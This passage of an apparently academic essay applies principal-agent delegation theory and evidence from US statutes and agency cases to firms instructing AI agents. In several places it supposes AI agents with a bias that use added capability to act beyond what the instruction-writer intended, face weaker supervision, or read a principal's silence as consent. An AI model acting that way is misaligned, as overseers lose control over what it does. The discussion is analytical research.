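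Both principles assume that the principal knows the agent's bias. If she does not, her expected loss from full delegation to an informed agent is the average of b², which can be large even when the average bias is zero. If an agent is equally likely to overshoot or undershoot by 0.3, the expected loss is 0.09, so with R = 1 the firm would do better to decide alone. *Tying the Politicians' Hands* (Laussel and Long, 2019) studies this problem for voters who write a constitution before they know what their future leaders will want. The best constitution sets both a floor and a cap on policy. The range between them widens as voters become less sure which policy will be right, and narrows as they become less sure of the politician's preferences. The result assumes that voters are more uncertain about the right policy than about the politician's preferences.

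A firm often knows little about the tendencies of a newly released AI model. If the new model is better informed than the old one but also harder to predict, the right range of discretion for it could be wider or narrower.

### When a less expert agent is better

A principal choosing between two agents with the same bias always prefers the more expert one if the less expert one simply fails to learn the facts some of the time, as in Bendor and Meirowitz's approach. The principal may not prefer the more expert agent if the less expert one always learns something but never the details.

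Suppose an agent can tell only whether the right cut is above or below $500,000, and the firm permits two cuts, $250,000 and $750,000. The agent still has a bias of 0.2, so when the right cut is in the lower half, it would prefer to cut $450,000. That is closer to $250,000 than to $750,000, so it makes the smaller cut, as the firm wants. The firm's average loss is 0.021, compared with 0.029 for a fully informed agent under the best ceiling. If the fully informed agent had the same two options, it would make the larger cut whenever the right one was above $300,000, and the firm's loss would be 0.041. The less informed agent can't act on its bias in this way because it can't tell when the right cut is between $300,000 and $500,000.

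In a revised version of their paper, Anesi and Seidmann (2011) prove that, at intermediate levels of bias, the principal strictly prefers some less expert agent to the expert whenever there are at least four possible states of the world. The same is true in Holmström's model, where the number of states is infinite. To benefit from this, a principal has to know which distinctions the agent cannot draw, and few firms could identify those for an AI model.

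Anesi and Seidmann mainly study cases where only a few answers can be right. If the right cut can only be $0, $500,000 or $1 million, the firm can permit just those three amounts. An agent with a bias of 0.2 will then always make the right cut, because the next option up is further from its ideal than the right cut is. Their own example is a jury that leans towards reaching some verdict and might convict on a lesser charge as a compromise. The judge limits this by telling jurors to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence.

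With few states, discretion also varies less regularly with bias. A higher bias still makes delegation less valuable, but a slight increase usually shifts the permitted decisions upwards without removing any. The uncertainty principle can fail too. The 2009 version of Anesi and Seidmann's paper gives an example with three states of unequal probability where greater risk makes delegation less valuable.

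Bendor and Meirowitz trace many results in this literature to a different assumption, that the outcome is equally uncertain whichever policy the agent chooses. They find that surprisingly few results depend on the principal's dislike of risk, which scholars had given more attention. The assumption of equal uncertainty is doubtful for the cloud bill. The firm knows fairly well what happens if it keeps its current servers and much less about what happens if it moves to a new supplier, so it can reduce its uncertainty without an expert by changing nothing.

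The ally principle can also fail when the agent is an organisation. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, models an agency in which a subordinate sets a policy and a boss can change it at some loss to himself. Suppose the principal's preferred policy is 0, the subordinate's is 5, and the boss steps in only if the policy is more than 2 away from his own preference. If the boss agrees with the principal, the subordinate can set the policy at 2 without being overruled. If the boss prefers −2, the subordinate has to set it at 0, which is what the principal wants. The principal therefore does better with a boss whose preference differs from hers in the opposite direction from the subordinate's. A firm would face the same problem with a lead AI agent that assigns work to other agents and corrects only their larger departures from what it wants.

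### Skill at carrying out decisions

In the models so far, a skilled agent is one that knows what to do, but skill can also mean being able to carry out what one intends. Huber and McCarty's *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004) concludes that standard principles of delegation no longer hold when agencies are bad at carrying out their intentions.

Huber and McCarty's companion chapter in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance* sets out the mechanism. A legislature passes a law that sets upper and lower bounds on policy, and a president can veto the law. An agency then aims for a policy, but the result differs from it by a random error of up to Ω in either direction. If the result falls outside the bounds, the legislature catches the agency with probability γ and imposes a penalty δ. The agency weighs this risk against its own preferences and may deliberately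 aim outside the bounds.

A clumsy agency will often break the law by accident even if it tries to obey. Moving its aim towards the permitted range therefore does less to reduce its risk of punishment, and it has less reason to give up the policy it prefers. When the expected penalty is small, the furthest that any law can move the agency's aim from its preferred policy is

γδ / [2(1 − β − γ)Ω]

where β is the chance that the president imposes his own preferred policy anyway, and γ is also the chance that the legislature does. Doubling the largest possible error halves this distance.

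Politicians who rely on a low-capacity agency have to allow it more latitude, or it will ignore the law. They can write more detailed laws for a more capable agency and expect it to comply. In this model, the more capable agency therefore gets less formal discretion, although politicians still prefer it and are more willing to pass new programmes for it to run. Jo notes a similar result in Huber and McCarty's treatment of bias, where the legislature gives a low-capacity agent more discretion the further the agent's aims are from its own, but would still choose an ally if it could.

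Huber and McCarty assume that the agency and the politicians are equally well informed, which separates skill in execution from knowledge. New AI models often improve in both. A firm may loosen its instruction because the new agent knows more about servers, or add six conditions because the new agent will reliably follow all six. These formal models don't show in general which change will be larger.

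Huber and McCarty also assume that authority comes through legislation. They contrast their account with that of the historian and political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who argued that agencies with a reputation for competence gained room to start new programmes without explicit legislative approval. In Carpenter's account, an agency's discretion would grow under an existing grant of authority.

### Formal and real authority

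*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) comes closest to modelling such growth in discretion. Its principal keeps the formal right to decide throughout, but how often the agent's choice prevails varies.

A principal and an agent can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and at least one would be very harmful, so neither would pick blindly. The agent learns the value of every project with probability e, and the principal with probability E. Each can raise their own probability by working harder. An informed principal chooses her favourite project. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite, and she approves it because on average it is better than doing nothing. The agent therefore has *real authority* with probability (1 − E)e.

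Let B be the principal's gain from her favourite project and α the fraction of B that she expects from the agent's favourite. If g(E) is her cost of becoming informed, she investigates up to the point where

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

The left side is what she gains from a slightly better chance of being informed, and the right side is what she gives up to get it. As e rises, she gains less from being informed because she could have relied on the agent instead, so she investigates less.

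For example, let α = 0.5 and g(E) = BE², and treat e as fixed by the agent's ability. With a weak agent that is informed 20 percent of the time, the principal chooses E = 0.45. The agent's choice prevails in 11 percent of cases, and in 44 percent nothing happens because neither knows enough to act. With a stronger agent that is informed 80 percent of the time, the principal chooses E = 0.30, and the agent's choice prevails in 56 percent of cases, even though her formal authority is the same.

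If she had kept investigating as much as before, the stronger agent's choice would have prevailed in 44 percent of cases. So the rise from 11 to 44 percent comes from the agent's ability alone, and the rise from 44 to 56 percent comes from weaker supervision. The first rise resembles the reach effect, because an agent that cannot find a worthwhile project cannot use its permission to propose one. The resemblance is incomplete because both agents in the model face the same list of projects, whereas a more capable AI agent may also add projects to the list.

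Aghion and Tirole identify several other conditions, including overload and urgency, that increase an agent's real authority without changing its formal position. If the principal in the example supervises three of the stronger agents, and her costs depend on her total effort, she chooses E = 0.10 for each, and each agent's choice prevails in 72 percent of cases. When a project loses value quickly, she investigates only briefly, and if she trusts the agent enough, she approves the proposal unchecked. Both conditions could easily arise in a firm where one employee supervises many fast-working AI agents.

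Other parts of the theory apply less well to AI agents. Aghion and Tirole's main reason for handing over formal authority is that people work harder to find good projects when nobody can overrule them. There is no obvious reason why an AI agent would search less thoroughly because a manager might reject its proposal.

Their suggestions for measuring real authority apply to AI agents. Researchers could use questionnaires, look at who benefits from decisions, record how many subordinates each superior oversees, or count how often superiors overrule subordinates. That count needs correcting, because an agent that expects a rejection may not make the proposal. Researchers cannot obtain any of these measures from the wording of a mandate.

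### Adding reach to the model

An agent in Holmström's model can choose any permitted decision, however little it knows. In these models, the principal can change what the instruction allows, but agents do not differ in what they can carry out. The models alone therefore cannot show that the same instruction gives more discretion to a more capable agent.

The model can easily include a limit on what the agent is able to do. In the cloud bill example with R = 1, a fully informed agent has a bias of 0.2 and an instruction with no ceiling. If it can only resize and delete servers, it may be unable to cut more than $800,000. It then behaves exactly as it would under the firm's best ceiling, and makes the cut it prefers in 60 percent of cases. Its successor can also rewrite software and change suppliers, which lets it cut up to $1.2 million, so it makes the cut it prefers in every case. The firm's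 average loss rises from 0.029 to 0.040, even though the instruction and the agent's knowledge and bias are unchanged.

More reach can also help the firm. If the first agent could cut no more than $300,000, the firm's loss would be 0.121, and the same upgrade would reduce it to 0.040. In both examples the instruction stays the same and the agent's latitude grows, but the upgrade hurts the firm only if the old limit restrained the agent's bias more than it blocked useful cuts.

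A firm that understood the change could write the $800,000 ceiling into the instruction and lose nothing. The principals in these models always make such adjustments because they know the agent's skill and bias, or at least how likely each bias is, before they decide what to permit. The prediction that more capable AI agents receive looser instructions therefore depends on firms learning about each new AI model and revising their instructions.

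The prediction also depends on bias staying the same as skill improves. Suppose an upgrade raises q from 0.2 to 0.8 but also raises b from 0.1 to 0.3, perhaps because the new agent pursues the stated target more single-mindedly. With R = 1 and no ceiling, the firm's loss rises from 0.077 to 0.107, and delegation goes from slightly better than deciding alone to clearly worse. These models take skill and bias as separate inputs, so only experiments and records of use can show whether the two change together in AI agents. Legislatures put their grants of discretion in writing, so researchers can check the predictions for them against statutes.

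## What coded statutes show about information and discretion

Epstein and O'Halloran measured the discretion in 257 major US laws from 1947 to 1992. They found that legislators leave more to the executive branch when a subject is complex and when the president belongs to their party. But their evidence on complexity concerns the subjects of laws and the workload of congressional committees, so it only weakly supports the idea that a more expert agency receives more discretion.

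### The discretion index

Epstein and O'Halloran started from the political scientist David Mayhew's list of important postwar laws. For each law, they used the summary in *Congressional Quarterly*, which divides the law into major provisions, 45 on average. They counted the provisions that gave the executive branch discretion and checked the summary for 14 kinds of procedural constraint. These include expiry dates, spending limits, public hearings, reports to Congress, appeals by people harmed by a decision, and a power for Congress to veto agency regulations.

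Their index is

discretion = r − f·r

Here r is the *delegation ratio*, the share of major provisions that delegate to the executive, and f is the share of the 14 kinds of constraint that appear at least once. The formula equals r(1 − f), which is 1 if every provision delegates and the law has no constraints, and 0 if no provision delegates.

The Trade Agreements Act of 1979 has 59 major provisions, and 24 of them delegate authority, so r is 0.41. The act contains 7 of the 14 kinds of constraint, so f is 0.5. Its discretion score is r − rf, which is 0.20 when calculated from unrounded values. An eighth kind of constraint would have lowered the score to 0.17.

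If Congress had instead added 59 provisions that delegated nothing, the delegation ratio would have halved and the score would have fallen to 0.10, although the president and the agencies would have kept all their powers. The index therefore measures the executive's share of the decisions in a law, not how much the executive can decide in total. It also gives every major provision the same weight, regardless of its importance, and counts a spending limit and a public hearing as equally restrictive.

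### Results for the 257 laws

The average law scores 0.18. Twenty-five laws score zero, and only nine score above 0.5. On average, 28 percent of a law's provisions delegate, and a law contains four or five of the 14 kinds of constraint. The most common kind is a special requirement for how the agency makes its rules, which appears in 79 percent of laws, and the least common is outside review of the agency's work, which appears in 7 percent.

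The laws with no discretion include those that admitted Alaska as a state and made Martin Luther King's birthday a holiday, along with several tax acts and Social Security increases. The act that created NASA in 1958 scores 0.51, and a 1965 law on health research facilities scores 0.93. Two laws score 1.00: a 1961 appropriation for development in Latin America and a 1969 amendment to the military draft.

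The tax acts fit poorly with the view that complexity leads to delegation. Few subjects are more technical than taxation, yet the Internal Revenue Code of 1954, with 71 major provisions, and the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981, with 80, both score zero. Epstein and O'Halloran argue that legislators gain politically from granting tax breaks to particular industries, so they think it worthwhile to work out the details themselves. They contrast this with airline safety, where legislators get no credit for preventing crashes. On their account, complexity matters most when legislators have little to gain from mastering the details.

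Average discretion fell over the period, from high levels in the 1960s to low ones in the 1980s. The share of provisions that delegate stayed fairly constant, while the number of constraints rose. Epstein and O'Halloran suggest that as government did more, a fixed number of legislators could oversee a smaller share of it, so they used procedural rules to bring in interest groups, courts and other officials as monitors. Agencies probably became more expert over those 45 years. If so, formal discretion fell as expertise grew. That doesn't show that expertise caused the decline, because divided government, in which the president's opponents control at least one chamber of Congress, also became more common.

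Epstein and O'Halloran then used regressions to separate these influences. Divided government is associated with about 4 percentage points less discretion. That is about the same reduction as two additional kinds of constraint, since each one removes 2 points in a law with the average delegation ratio. On a finer measure, based on seats in Congress, discretion is also lower when the opposition is stronger, falling by 1.7 points when the opposition's lead grows by 10 percentage points. Congress also delegates more when the committee that reported the bill has unusual views for its party, presumably because other legislators trust that committee less with the details.

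They used three measures of the committee behind each law to gauge how much information a subject demands, and discretion rises with all three: how many hearings the committee held on average, how many of these were to oversee agencies, and how wide a range of agencies and subjects it covered.

| Measure of the committee | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Rise in discretion per standard deviation |
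|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of hearings | 0.001 | 24.1 | about 2.4 points |
| Average number of oversight hearings | 0.01 | 2.4 | about 2.4 points |
| Scope of jurisdiction | 0.01 | 4.8 | about 4.8 points |

The last column is the product of the two before it. It is approximate because Epstein and O'Halloran give these coefficients to only one significant figure, but the effect for hearings seems to be roughly 2 to 3 points. That is modest, since discretion has a standard deviation of 16 points. It is about as large as the effects of party conflict and of unusual committees on the same scale.

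The result is probably less certain than it looks. The regressions use 292 observations, because a law that went to several committees counts more than once. But all the laws from one committee share that committee's average number of hearings. The House had only 22 standing committees at the end of the period, so the evidence for the effect of information is closer to 22 cases than to 292.

### Complex subjects and expert agencies

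In the theory, a legislature gives an agency discretion because the agency knows more than it does. The number of hearings instead measures how much work a subject makes for Congress. Committees hold hearings partly to learn, so a committee that holds many may end up better informed than one that holds few. That would narrow the agency's informational advantage, and the theory would then predict less discretion.

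Hearings also have purposes other than learning. Epstein and O'Halloran quote the political scientist Nelson Polsby, who describes them as a way to make a record, calm fears and win over waverers, as well as to hear from experts. A committee may hold a hundred hearings because its subject is difficult, controversial or important to voters. The scope of a committee's jurisdiction is a useful check, and it has a correlation of 0.63 with the number of hearings, but it does not measure an agency's knowledge either. A committee that covers twelve agencies has more to learn than one that covers two, regardless of how competent those agencies are.

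A direct test would compare a more expert agency with a less expert one on the same subject. Researchers might measure expertise by the qualifications of an agency's staff, the size of its laboratories or the accuracy of its past forecasts. In Epstein and O'Halloran's data, the subject, agency and committee change together from law to law. Laws from the Armed Services Committee leave more discretion than its number of hearings would predict, and laws from the Appropriations Committee leave less, so something about these subjects besides their complexity affects the discretion scores.

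Whether Congress lacks the knowledge to write detailed laws is disputed. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Statutory Delegations and Detailed Instructions* (2025), a report by a legal advocacy group, examines the statutes that agencies cited for their major regulations in two years. It argues that Congress can give agencies detailed directions and often has. But it accepts that Congress hardly ever sets a standard that requires technical fact-finding, such as a limit of 15 micrograms of lead per litre of drinking water. This concession fits the information hypothesis better than the counts of hearings do, because it concerns decisions on which an agency's scientists know more than legislators. But it is about the type of decision, so it doesn't show whether Congress would give more discretion to an agency with better scientists.

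Like any instruction-based measure, the index does not depend on an agency's ability. The Trade Agreements Act scores 0.20 whether the officials who apply it are novices or have thirty years' experience. The index also compares different laws as Congress passed them, so it can provide evidence about the grant effect but not the reach effect.

### Criticism of the index

The index has critics even as a measure of formal discretion. In *The Constraining Power of the Purse*, Bolton and Thrower (2015) compared the text of two laws with their index scores and found both scores wrong.

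The Revenue and Expenditure Control Act of 1968 has a score of zero. The act capped the number of federal civilian employees and let the director of the Bureau of the Budget move vacancies between agencies whenever the director thought this necessary for "the more efficient operation of the government". That was a considerable power, since agencies can do little without staff. The act also let the Treasury exempt some corporations from certain tax requirements.

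The score for the 1961 appropriation for Latin America is wrong in the opposite direction. A score of 1.00 means that a law has no constraints, but this one forbids the use of its $500 million for loans at interest rates that the Inter-American Development Bank considers excessive or that exceed the legal rate in the borrowing country. The index would miss this rule even if the coder had read it, because the rule limits the policy itself, and all but a few of the 14 kinds of constraint it counts concern procedure. The Senate committee's report on the law also required reports twice a year, which is one of the 14 kinds, but the coders worked from the summary.

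Bolton and Thrower picked their two laws because the scores were extreme, so it is hard to tell from them how common such errors are. A broader check suggests that the coding method mostly explains why some laws appear to give no discretion. Clouser McCann and Shipan (2021), in *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?*, searched the full texts of significant laws from 1947 to 2016, along with a database of agency regulations. They found that less than 1 percent of the laws delegate nothing, compared with nearly 10 percent of major laws in Epstein and O'Halloran's coding.

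The Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, one of the 25 laws with a score of zero, shows how both figures can arise. It dictates the exact warning for every packet and bans cigarette advertising on radio and television, which leaves agencies little to decide. But it also lets the Federal Trade Commission make rules on other tobacco advertising after July 1971, if the commission tells Congress first. A coder who looks for any delegation will count that clause, while one who works from a summary of the main provisions may never see it. Clouser McCann and Shipan's threshold is so low that nearly every law meets it, so their finding corrects the number of zeros but doesn't provide a better scale for comparing laws.

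Errors of this kind would matter less if they were random. But if the summary writers were more likely to mention an agency's powers when summarizing environmental laws than tax laws, the coding would exaggerate the difference between those subjects, and some of that exaggeration would appear in the regressions as an effect of complexity.

Bolton and Thrower raise several other problems. The index counts kinds of constraint, not instances, so a law with a hundred time limits appears less constraining than a law with one time limit and one reporting requirement. It covers only major laws, which tend to be one-off events on different subjects, so comparisons over time are difficult. Many of these laws give powers to several agencies at once, and the index can't show how much each agency received. It also can't show Congress taking discretion away. A law that only removed an agency's powers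 would score zero, the same as a law that creates a public holiday.

Their own measure uses the yearly budget process. They divide the money Congress gives an agency by the number of pages of instructions to that agency in the appropriations committee's report. From 1980 to 2013 the average was about $134 million a page. Because every agency in the data has a budget each year, they can follow one agency over time. They find that an agency gets 16 to 24 percent less money per page from a chamber controlled by the president's opponents, which agrees with Epstein and O'Halloran's result for divided government.

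This measure is weak for regulators, whose influence may have little to do with their spending. A few hundred officials can write a rule that costs an industry billions of dollars. The measure also combines permission with capacity, since money lets an agency hire staff and do more under existing laws. That brings it closer to effective latitude than the index, but only for the capacity that Congress funds. Bolton and Thrower use it to test theories about party control, military combat and agencies' independence from the president, but not whether more expert agencies receive more discretion.

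### Statute length and machine reading

Hand coding is slow and requires judgement, so other researchers have looked for simpler measures. The political scientists John Huber and Charles Shipan (2002) used statute length in their study of US state laws on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. They assumed that a legislature that writes more on the same subject is trying harder to limit its agency's discretion.

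Huber and Shipan also separated statements of policy from statements of procedure, and argued that procedure restricts an agency much less. An official who must write a report, consult certain groups and meet a deadline can still choose almost any policy, unless the law also specifies the policy. The discretion index fell after the 1960s because laws acquired more constraints, most of them procedural. If Huber and Shipan are right, and Epstein and O'Halloran wrong, about how little force such constraints have, agencies may have lost much less discretion than the index suggests.

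Length is also a flawed measure, because extra pages can grant extra powers. Bolton and Thrower found that when an agency's budget is 1 percent larger, the committee's report on it is about 0.4 percent longer. Grants of authority and limits on authority tend to appear together, and a page count includes both. Comparing laws on a single programme, as Huber and Shipan did, reduces this problem because the laws cover roughly the same tasks. A page count across all subjects would mostly reflect how much Congress had to write about each one.

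Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2020), in *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts*, used software to identify the subject and verb of each legal statement, then classified the statement by its wording. If the subject is the governor and the verb is "shall" followed by an action, the statement counts as a delegation. "Shall not" makes it a constraint, and "may" makes it a permission. The grammar matters because a program that only searches for words would wrongly treat "shall not be expected" as an order.

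Vannoni and colleagues checked the software against more than 150 European laws that the political scientist Fabio Franchino had coded by hand. For delegations, the two sets of counts had an R² of 0.44, meaning that one accounts for 44 percent of the variation in the other. For constraints, it was only 0.06. The software also found about twice as many delegations as Franchino, probably because he treated several related sentences as one. On a separate sample of delegations, it agreed with human coders more than 80 percent of the time. The software is therefore a fair guide to delegation, but on this evidence it is close to useless for constraints. Vannoni and colleagues suggest that the European hand coding may partly explain the poor match on constraints, because deciding what counts as one is subjective.

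The rules also capture legal authority better than they capture discretion. The software counts "The governor shall appoint a board by June" as a delegation, though it leaves the governor no choice about whether to act. It counts "The governor may appoint a board," which does leave that choice, separately as a permission.

Vannoni and colleagues adapted Epstein and O'Halloran's formula to state governors. They could not list every possible kind of constraint across 50 states and a century, so they divided the number of constraints on the governor by the number of all legal statements in that session's laws. This makes the constraint term so small that the adapted formula in effect measures only delegation. If one statement in a thousand constrains the governor, the score falls by a tenth of one percent, whereas seven kinds of constraint in Epstein and O'Halloran's index halve it. Using the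 adapted formula, Vannoni and colleagues found that legislatures delegate more to governors when one party controls the governorship and both chambers, as Epstein and O'Halloran had found for Congress.

Jason Anastasopoulos and Anthony Bertelli used machine learning, in which a program learns to code texts from examples instead of following fixed rules. According to Bocconi University's *Machine Learning Helps Us Understand Legislative Texts*, their method is easy to apply to many fields of research, but it can't replace human labour entirely because a qualified researcher must first code some of the texts. The program will also learn that researcher's mistakes. *Identifying Delegation and Constraints in Legislative Texts* (Pagano, Franchino and colleagues, 2024) combines fixed rules with language software that recognises the names of institutions, and applies this method to both delegations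 and constraints in European Union law.

These methods let researchers analyze far more law than any team of coders could read. Their only input is the text, so they add no information about the agencies.

### When states made their agencies more professional

Vannoni and colleagues also provide a test that comes closer to changing the agent while keeping the principal the same. During the twentieth century, US states introduced merit systems, which hire officials for their qualifications and stop politicians from dismissing them at will. If legislatures give more discretion to more expert officials, they should have written less detailed laws afterwards, since more professional officials need less guidance. If they worry more about drift, they should have written more detailed laws, because they could no longer threaten officials with dismissal.

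After a state introduced a merit system, its statutes became more detailed, with about 15 percent more legal provisions than would otherwise be expected (95 percent confidence interval, about 1 to 30 percent). The comparison covers all 50 states from 1900 to 2000 and accounts for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes and each state's own trend. Detail was not already rising before the reforms, and the increase appeared in the two-year period after each reform. The estimate was similar in five versions of the analysis, although in one it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

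This result counts against a simple rule that better agents get looser instructions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because a merit system makes officials harder to dismiss as well as better qualified. Politicians' loss of control over officials may have outweighed a real increase in their trust. The result would also fit Huber and McCarty's model, in which politicians write more detailed laws for capable agencies because those agencies can follow them.

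The measure is also open to question because it counts every legal provision in a state's new laws, whether or not it concerns an agency. All types of provision increased after the reforms, including permissions and delegations as well as constraints. Legislatures may therefore have given officials more tasks, with about as much freedom in each. Vannoni and colleagues interpret the increase as a loss of discretion, which is plausible for laws that regulate existing programmes in more detail, but less so for laws that create new ones.

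The 15 percent figure covers what legislatures wrote after their officials changed, but not anything those officials did differently under existing statutes. Evidence of that has to come from the history of the agencies.

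## Public agencies that found new powers in old statutes

Courts often decide whether an old statute covers something officials have only recently begun to do. These disputes are the closest human parallel to the reach effect, because the text stays the same while its use grows. But in the two best-known recent American examples, climate rules and tariffs, the officials had not become much more capable. New problems, new political aims and a Congress that rarely revised its laws explain more of the growth. Older agencies that built up skilled staffs provide better evidence that ability matters.

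### Ends and means in law

In *Federalist* 44, Madison defended the clause of the US Constitution that lets Congress make laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its other powers. He argued that listing every permitted means instead would have required "a complete digest of laws on every subject" that the Constitution covers, with provision for every future change. Listing the forbidden means would have been risky, because any means the drafters forgot to forbid would look like one they had granted. He also observed that the proper means can change "whilst the object remains the same".

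Madison therefore expected a fixed grant of power to cover different acts at different times. But his principle includes only the means *necessary* for an end. A firm can usually cut its cloud bill without changing supplier, so under his principle an instruction to cut the bill would not usually authorize a change. He also expected disputes over what was necessary, and relied on the executive, the courts and finally the voters to correct a Congress that claimed too much power.

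American agency law also extends authority to necessary or incidental acts, and it lets that authority change with circumstances. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's objectives "when the agent determines how to act", not on what either party had in mind at the start. A warehouse manager who hears a flood warning may move the stock upstairs, although nobody mentioned floods. Knowledge can also reduce authority. An agent who learns that the principal is suing a supplier can no longer reasonably sign a contract with that supplier. The set of permitted plans, P in the formal argument, can grow or shrink as the agent learns more, even if the wording of the instruction stays the same.

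Earlier courts were often stricter. Justice Neil Gorsuch collects examples in his concurring opinion in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court's decision on tariffs. In 1827, an English court held that a document letting an agent act "generally" for his principal did not let him accept certain debts on the principal's behalf. In 1841, another held that the manager of a mine could not borrow on the owner's credit, even in a sudden emergency, because borrowing was not a usual part of running a mine. Both the strict and the permissive approach let agents use ordinary means without asking. The approaches differ over unusual means, which account for much of what a more capable agent can do that a less capable one can't.

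### Greenhouse gases and the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in its administrator's judgment, contributes to pollution dangerous to public health or "welfare". The act defines "air pollutant" to include any physical or chemical substance emitted into the outdoor air. When private organisations asked the EPA to regulate four greenhouse gases from vehicles, the agency refused. It argued that the act gave it no such power and that, even if it did, using the power would be unwise.

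In *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), outsiders won a ruling that the agency had a power it denied having. Five of the nine justices held that greenhouse gases fit the Clean Air Act's definition of a pollutant. The EPA could avoid regulating them only by finding that they do not contribute to climate change, or by reasonably explaining why it could not or would not decide whether they do. A general preference for voluntary programmes was not enough. *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act* (Heinzerling, 2007), by the lawyer who wrote the petitioners' briefs, had argued for the same reading of the act.

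This result came from growing evidence that greenhouse gases cause harm, not from growing ability at the EPA, which had been writing emission standards for other pollutants for decades. Because the act required the EPA to deal with whatever proved dangerous, the new evidence enlarged the agency's task. In the formal argument's terms, more plans fell within P, while F(k), the plans the agency could carry out, stayed much the same. For an AI agent, P and F(k) can grow together. If a firm tells its agent to "remove any server that is a security risk", the discovery of a new kind of flaw gives the agent more to do, and a more capable agent may discover the flaw itself.

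Within seven years the EPA was claiming more power than the Court would accept. The agency argued that its permit programmes for factories and power stations also applied to sources whose only large emissions were greenhouse gases. The Supreme Court later said this reading would have covered millions of small sources, such as hotels and office buildings, that had never needed such permits. The EPA itself thought it could not manage so many permits, and had raised the emission thresholds in the statute to exclude most of the small sources.

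The justices rejected the EPA's reading in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), but they let the agency require the best available technology for greenhouse gases at sources that already needed a permit for other pollutants. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rejects EPA's Expansive Regulation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, those sources produced 83 percent of all greenhouse gases from stationary sources. Counting the sources the EPA lost would greatly exaggerate how much latitude it lost, because it could still regulate most of the emissions.

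The EPA's limited capacity weakened its argument in this case, because Congress was unlikely to have meant something that created an impossible workload. An agency that could process millions of permits cheaply would have had a better argument. Greater capacity might have affected how judges read the statute, as well as what the agency could do under it. The novelty of the claim would still have counted against the EPA.

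The third case concerned power stations. One section of the act tells the EPA to base certain limits on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had used this section only a handful of times since 1970, such as to limit acid mist from sulphuric acid plants and gases from landfills. In 2015 it set limits for power stations on the assumption that companies would produce less electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and solar power. The Court ruled in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022) that the section did not clearly authorise the agency to force a nationwide move away from coal.

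Between the first case and the third, the presidency had passed to a party that wanted stronger climate policy, and Congress had failed to pass a major climate law. The EPA probably also understood the electricity system better than it had in 1970. But these cases don't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of the agency's political leaders' new aims.

### When the legislature does not revise its laws

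Freeman and Spence (2014), in *Old Statutes, New Problems*, describe how a polarised Congress is less likely to update regulatory laws, so agencies have to deal with new economic, scientific and technological problems under statutes written for older ones. The statutes often fit the new problems poorly, and officials have to make delicate legal and political judgments about how far they can take the text. Freeman and Spence conclude that agencies are better suited than courts to do this updating.

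The pattern is older than the current polarisation. A review of the article in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, gives the example of the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899. To protect shipping, the act prohibited throwing "any refuse matter" into navigable waters. Officials used it for that purpose for about two-thirds of a century before the federal government began to use it against industrial pollution. The officials of the 1960s could measure pollution better than those of 1899, but they also worked for a public that had begun to care about it.

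The principals in the formal models revise their instructions whenever the agent or the problem changes. Congress often can't, so when an agency does more under an old law, that doesn't necessarily mean legislators want it to. A firm can rewrite an instruction more easily, but the effect is similar if nobody rereads it when a new AI model arrives.

Courts also react to stalled legislatures, though not always in the same way. *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?* (Wallach, 2013) argues that courts are more sympathetic to a novel reading when Congress has shown that it cannot legislate on the subject. But when the Supreme Court ended a federal ban on evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, it treated Congress's failure to extend the ban as a point against the government. A principal's silence can mean consent, refusal or inattention, and an agent that wants to act has a reason to interpret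 it as consent.

### Tariffs under an emergency law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president "regulate … importation" of foreign property after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. In 2025 President Donald Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the act to impose tariffs, starting with 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican imports and 10 percent on most Chinese imports. He then added at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, and at one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), in practice he used the tariffs to press other countries on foreign policy.

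On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the 1977 act authorises no tariffs. All six justices in the majority agreed on a textual argument. The act lists nine things a president may do, such as investigate, block or prohibit transactions, and does not mention tariffs or duties. Many other statutes let officials "regulate" something, but the government could not name one where that included a power to tax. It conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate securities trading but not tax it. The act also lets the president regulate exports, which the Constitution does not allow the government to tax.

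The majority also looked at the other laws in which Congress had let presidents set tariffs. Those laws use words such as "duty" and cap the rate, limit the duration or require an investigation first. In a separate opinion, Justice Elena Kagan argued that the government's reading would make these limits pointless, because a president could avoid a 15 percent cap and a 150-day limit by declaring an emergency. The same reasoning could apply to instructions given to an AI agent. If a firm lets its agent sign contracts of up to $10,000 under one procedure, the instruction "reduce our cloud bill" is unlikely to permit a contract for $1 million.

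The government and the main dissent argued that a power to ban imports must include the milder power to tax them. The majority answered that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises revenue. This distinction matters for the third premise of the argument about AI agents, that an instruction covers some of the new means. A firm that lets its agent shut down servers has not also let it rent them to strangers, even though renting them out is less drastic.

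Greater presidential ability cannot explain the tariffs. Earlier presidents had the means, since they had used other laws to impose tariffs on products from car tyres to washing machines, but in nearly fifty years none had used the 1977 act to impose them. The closest precedent was a set of temporary tariffs that Richard Nixon imposed in 1971 under other laws. Government lawyers relied on the 1977 act's predecessor, which contained the same phrase, only when they later had to defend those tariffs in court. In 2025, the president's aims changed, as did how far he was willing to test the text. In the formal models, this would be a change in the agent's bias rather than its skill.

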